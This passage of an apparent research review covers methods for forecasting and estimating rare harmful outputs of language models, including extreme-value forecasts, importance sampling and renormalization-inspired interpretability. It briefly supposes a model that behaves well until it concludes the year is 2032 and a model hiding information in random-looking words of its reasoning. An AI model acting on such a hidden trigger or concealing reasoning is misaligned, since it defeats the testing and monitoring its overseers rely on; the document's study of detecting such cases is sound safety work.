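If the altered model gives a harmful answer a thousand times more often than the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

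They then predicted the worst cases in 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%, and the predictions were close. However, they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the larger set had other versions in the smaller one. The larger set was also little more than twice the size of the smaller. Both make this an easier test than forecasting for new users.

Schwarzer and Niekum found a case where forecasts of this kind consistently fail. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model begins its answer with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for the worst deployment prompts in all 11 models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

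The forecast error has several sources. One is noise in the highest test scores, which with ten points tends to make the forecast too high. Another is that log S may bend away from the line beyond the test scores, which can make the forecast too high or too low depending on the direction of the bend. The most dangerous error arises when the test contains no example of some rare kind of prompt. A kind that makes up one prompt in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000, but a million deployment prompts will include about a hundred of them. The line then describes only the other prompts, and no fitting method can correct for this if the model's scores on common prompts carry no information about the rare kind.

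Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make its behavior easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. For the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced it by a factor of about three. The method works only if the training set contains the rare kinds of prompt, so a kind that nobody has collected remains a problem.

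### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Extreme-value forecasts use only the model's scores, not how it computes them. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that use a model's weights and internal signals to estimate the probability of a rare output. At the center, Wu and Hilton compared four methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random token sequences of eight types, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next one, which had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each model on about four billion inputs of each type to find the true probabilities, but each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

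- **Token-by-token importance sampling** raises the frequency of each input token that seems to favor the rare output, and treats the tokens as independent.
- **Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling** changes one token at a time in a random walk that favors promising inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.
- **Quadratic logit decomposition** records the model's last internal signal for n random inputs and splits each signal into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about four billion artificial signals, and the estimate is the fraction of them that would produce the rare output.
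- **Gaussian extrapolation** fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score, and reads the probability from its tail.

Both kinds of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition. Gaussian extrapolation did worst, hardly better than giving the same number for every token. The token-by-token method worked best on the smaller models and the random walk worked best on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

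This ranking depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate that is ten times too low costs 6.7, and one that is ten times too high costs 1.4. The loss is infinite when q is zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. In practice, nobody would know the true probabilities.

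*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and tokens without this adjustment. Importance sampling then often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, most of all for the rarest tokens.

Their own method divides the rare event into easier stages. It starts with many internal signals, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter limit. If one signal in ten meets each of nine successive limits, the estimated probability is 10^−9. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer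 model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. An auditor might accept that bias to avoid missing a catastrophe, but might not if they can investigate only a few false alarms.

Importance sampling is still hardest to trust in the cases that matter most. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagined a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behavior, a tester would have to forge documents that convince the model of the date. A method that examines the model's internals might instead find, say, three signals that each check one detail of the date, and reveal that all three together lead to the bad behavior, without needing an input that activates them all.

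Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the arithmetic behind this idea. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred, multiplying their probabilities gives (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. This assumes the features are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 1/100. Correlation between features can therefore cause a much larger error in this estimate than in an average.

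Estimates from the weights can be more efficient than sampling, though so far this has been shown only for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method describes the distribution of signals in each layer by averages, covariances and higher-order statistics, and uses the weights to calculate how these change from one layer to the next, without running any inputs through the network. They proved that, for wide enough networks of fixed depth, this method can match the accuracy of sampling while reducing the computation by a factor proportional to the width.

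The advantage was especially large for rare events. In networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the method took about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% for events with probabilities of about two in a million, which would almost never appear in that many samples. The method did less well in deeper networks. In one comparison with eight hidden layers, its most detailed version was worse than sampling.

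Wu and colleagues call their target a quenched average, a term from the physics of frozen disorder in materials such as metals. Their method takes the weights of one network and averages only over inputs, whereas most theories of wide networks average over the weights. A rare behavior that only some runs have would disappear in an average over runs, so an estimate for one network has to use that network's own weights. The present method cannot handle some of the structure in trained weights, and finding that structure may require a record of training.

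### Whether two runs have the same tail

An extreme-value forecast for one model would be more useful if it also held for the next training run. None of these forecasting studies fitted the tail separately for several pretraining runs of the same set-up, so nobody knows how much the tail's slope varies between runs.

A small difference in slope would change the forecast a lot. Suppose the worst test prompt in a thousand has a p of 10^−4 in each of two runs. With each tenfold increase in prompts, the exponent is multiplied by two thirds in one run and by 0.8 in the other. The forecasts for the worst prompt in a million are then 6.5% and 0.9%. A difference in slope of this size could easily come from the choice of test prompts, because ten points determine the slope only to within about a third, even if the tail is straight. To tell whether the runs themselves differ, a researcher would have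 to fit each run on several separate sets of prompts and check whether the slopes vary more between runs than within them.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that rare failures differ between runs. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) tests small transformers on sorting short sequences, using all 19,530 possible inputs. With one mixture of training data, the number of errors ranged from 0 to 68 across seeds, with an average of 15. If every seed had the same small chance of an error on each input, the counts would have a standard deviation of only about 4. Even the worst network was 99.65% accurate, and a random test of 100 inputs would have missed all its errors about 70% of the time.

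Certified robustness also depends on the tail, because one harmful change to an image is enough to lose it. The best and worst of Le and Cao's ten digit-recognition networks differed by 83 percentage points in robustness.

### The analogy with gases

An engineer can build a safe engine without following any of the roughly 10^23 gas molecules in it, because pressure and temperature are enough. Some researchers and the proponents of learning mechanics expect the same of neural networks. On this view, the objects worth studying are at a much higher level than single weights, and the number of weights is no reason to think that people cannot understand or secure a model. This does not imply that aligning a highly capable model will be easy.

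Critics reply that weights, unlike molecules, are not interchangeable. Researchers have found large language models in which removing a single weight badly damages the whole model, while no single molecule matters to an engine. Defenders answer that a network whose output was very sensitive to many of its weights would be very hard to train, so trained networks must be fairly stable. Most weights are therefore unlikely to be critical, but a few may still be.

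Another objection is that the simple laws found so far depend very little on what the data mean. For example, Gheissari and Jagannath's theorem gives the same equation for many kinds of noise. Such a law holds as well for meaningless data as for human text, so it may explain which learning rate works but not what the model has learned to do. Defenders point out that some theories do take the data as an input. Critics respond that those theories use only coarse summaries of the data, and that someone would still need a theory of the data itself.

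Bulk matter can also surprise chemists. Some substances crystallize in one form for years until a more stable form appears. Laboratories then struggle to make the old form, because a trace of the new crystal is enough to convert the rest. Chemical engineers limit such surprises by controlling process conditions closely, but users want a chatbot to work in conditions nobody foresaw.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The pressure of a gas is an average over its molecules, so one unusually fast molecule makes no difference. The pressure of a mixture of fuel and air does not depend on any one spark either, but a single spark can make the mixture explode. A theory that predicts only the pressure would be useless for predicting the explosion. The analogy is therefore good support for predicting test loss from a few summary numbers, but weak support for ruling out a rare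 catastrophe. To use it for safety, its defenders need to show that the details they discard cannot add up to something harmful.

### A proposal from renormalization

Physicists use a method called renormalization to decide which details a description can leave out. Each step replaces small groups of parts, such as blocks of neighboring spins, with single averaged parts, then adjusts the interaction strengths so that the coarser description still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Physicists call strengths that grow over many steps relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. A strength that halves at each step falls to about a thousandth of its original value after ten steps.

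*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, February 2026) proposes using this method to build tools for inspecting neural networks. A researcher would choose a set of internal features, a level of detail, and one or more measurable behaviors with a tolerated error. The tool would return a smaller set of features, rank them by their influence on those behaviors, and put an upper limit on the influence of everything it left out. The aim is to guarantee that, given the coarse description, no change confined to the discarded features can alter the chosen behavior by more than ε. Present tools offer no such limit. For example, a model could hide information in words of its written reasoning that look random, and a tool that treats those words as noise would miss it.

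Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. In a magnet, distance determines which spins to group together, but nobody knows what should replace distance in a network. A poor choice can fail even in physics. For example, one simple way of removing spins from a two-dimensional magnet leaves a description with complicated long-range interactions. They expect the first rigorous results in toy models, and they say the limits they consider achievable are statements about probabilities.

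The guarantee would also depend on which behavior the researcher chose. If a researcher chose the average loss with a tolerated error of 0.0001, the coarse description could omit the fault that appears on one token in a million, because that fault changes the loss by only 0.00001. The Alignment Research Center met the same difficulty with methods that learn features by how well they describe typical signals. Such a method may leave out a feature for lethality, which barely helps to describe ordinary inputs but is essential for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The researcher would therefore have to name the rare behavior in advance, and the proof would have to cover inputs that no test contains.

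A guarantee proved for one network also may not carry over to the next run of the same training. In physics, many materials that differ in their microscopic details have the same relevant strengths, so one theory describes them all. If neural networks behaved similarly, small changes in the data or the initial weights would not greatly alter the relevant features or their ranking. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks must have this property. Without it, the developer would have to prove the guarantee again after each run.
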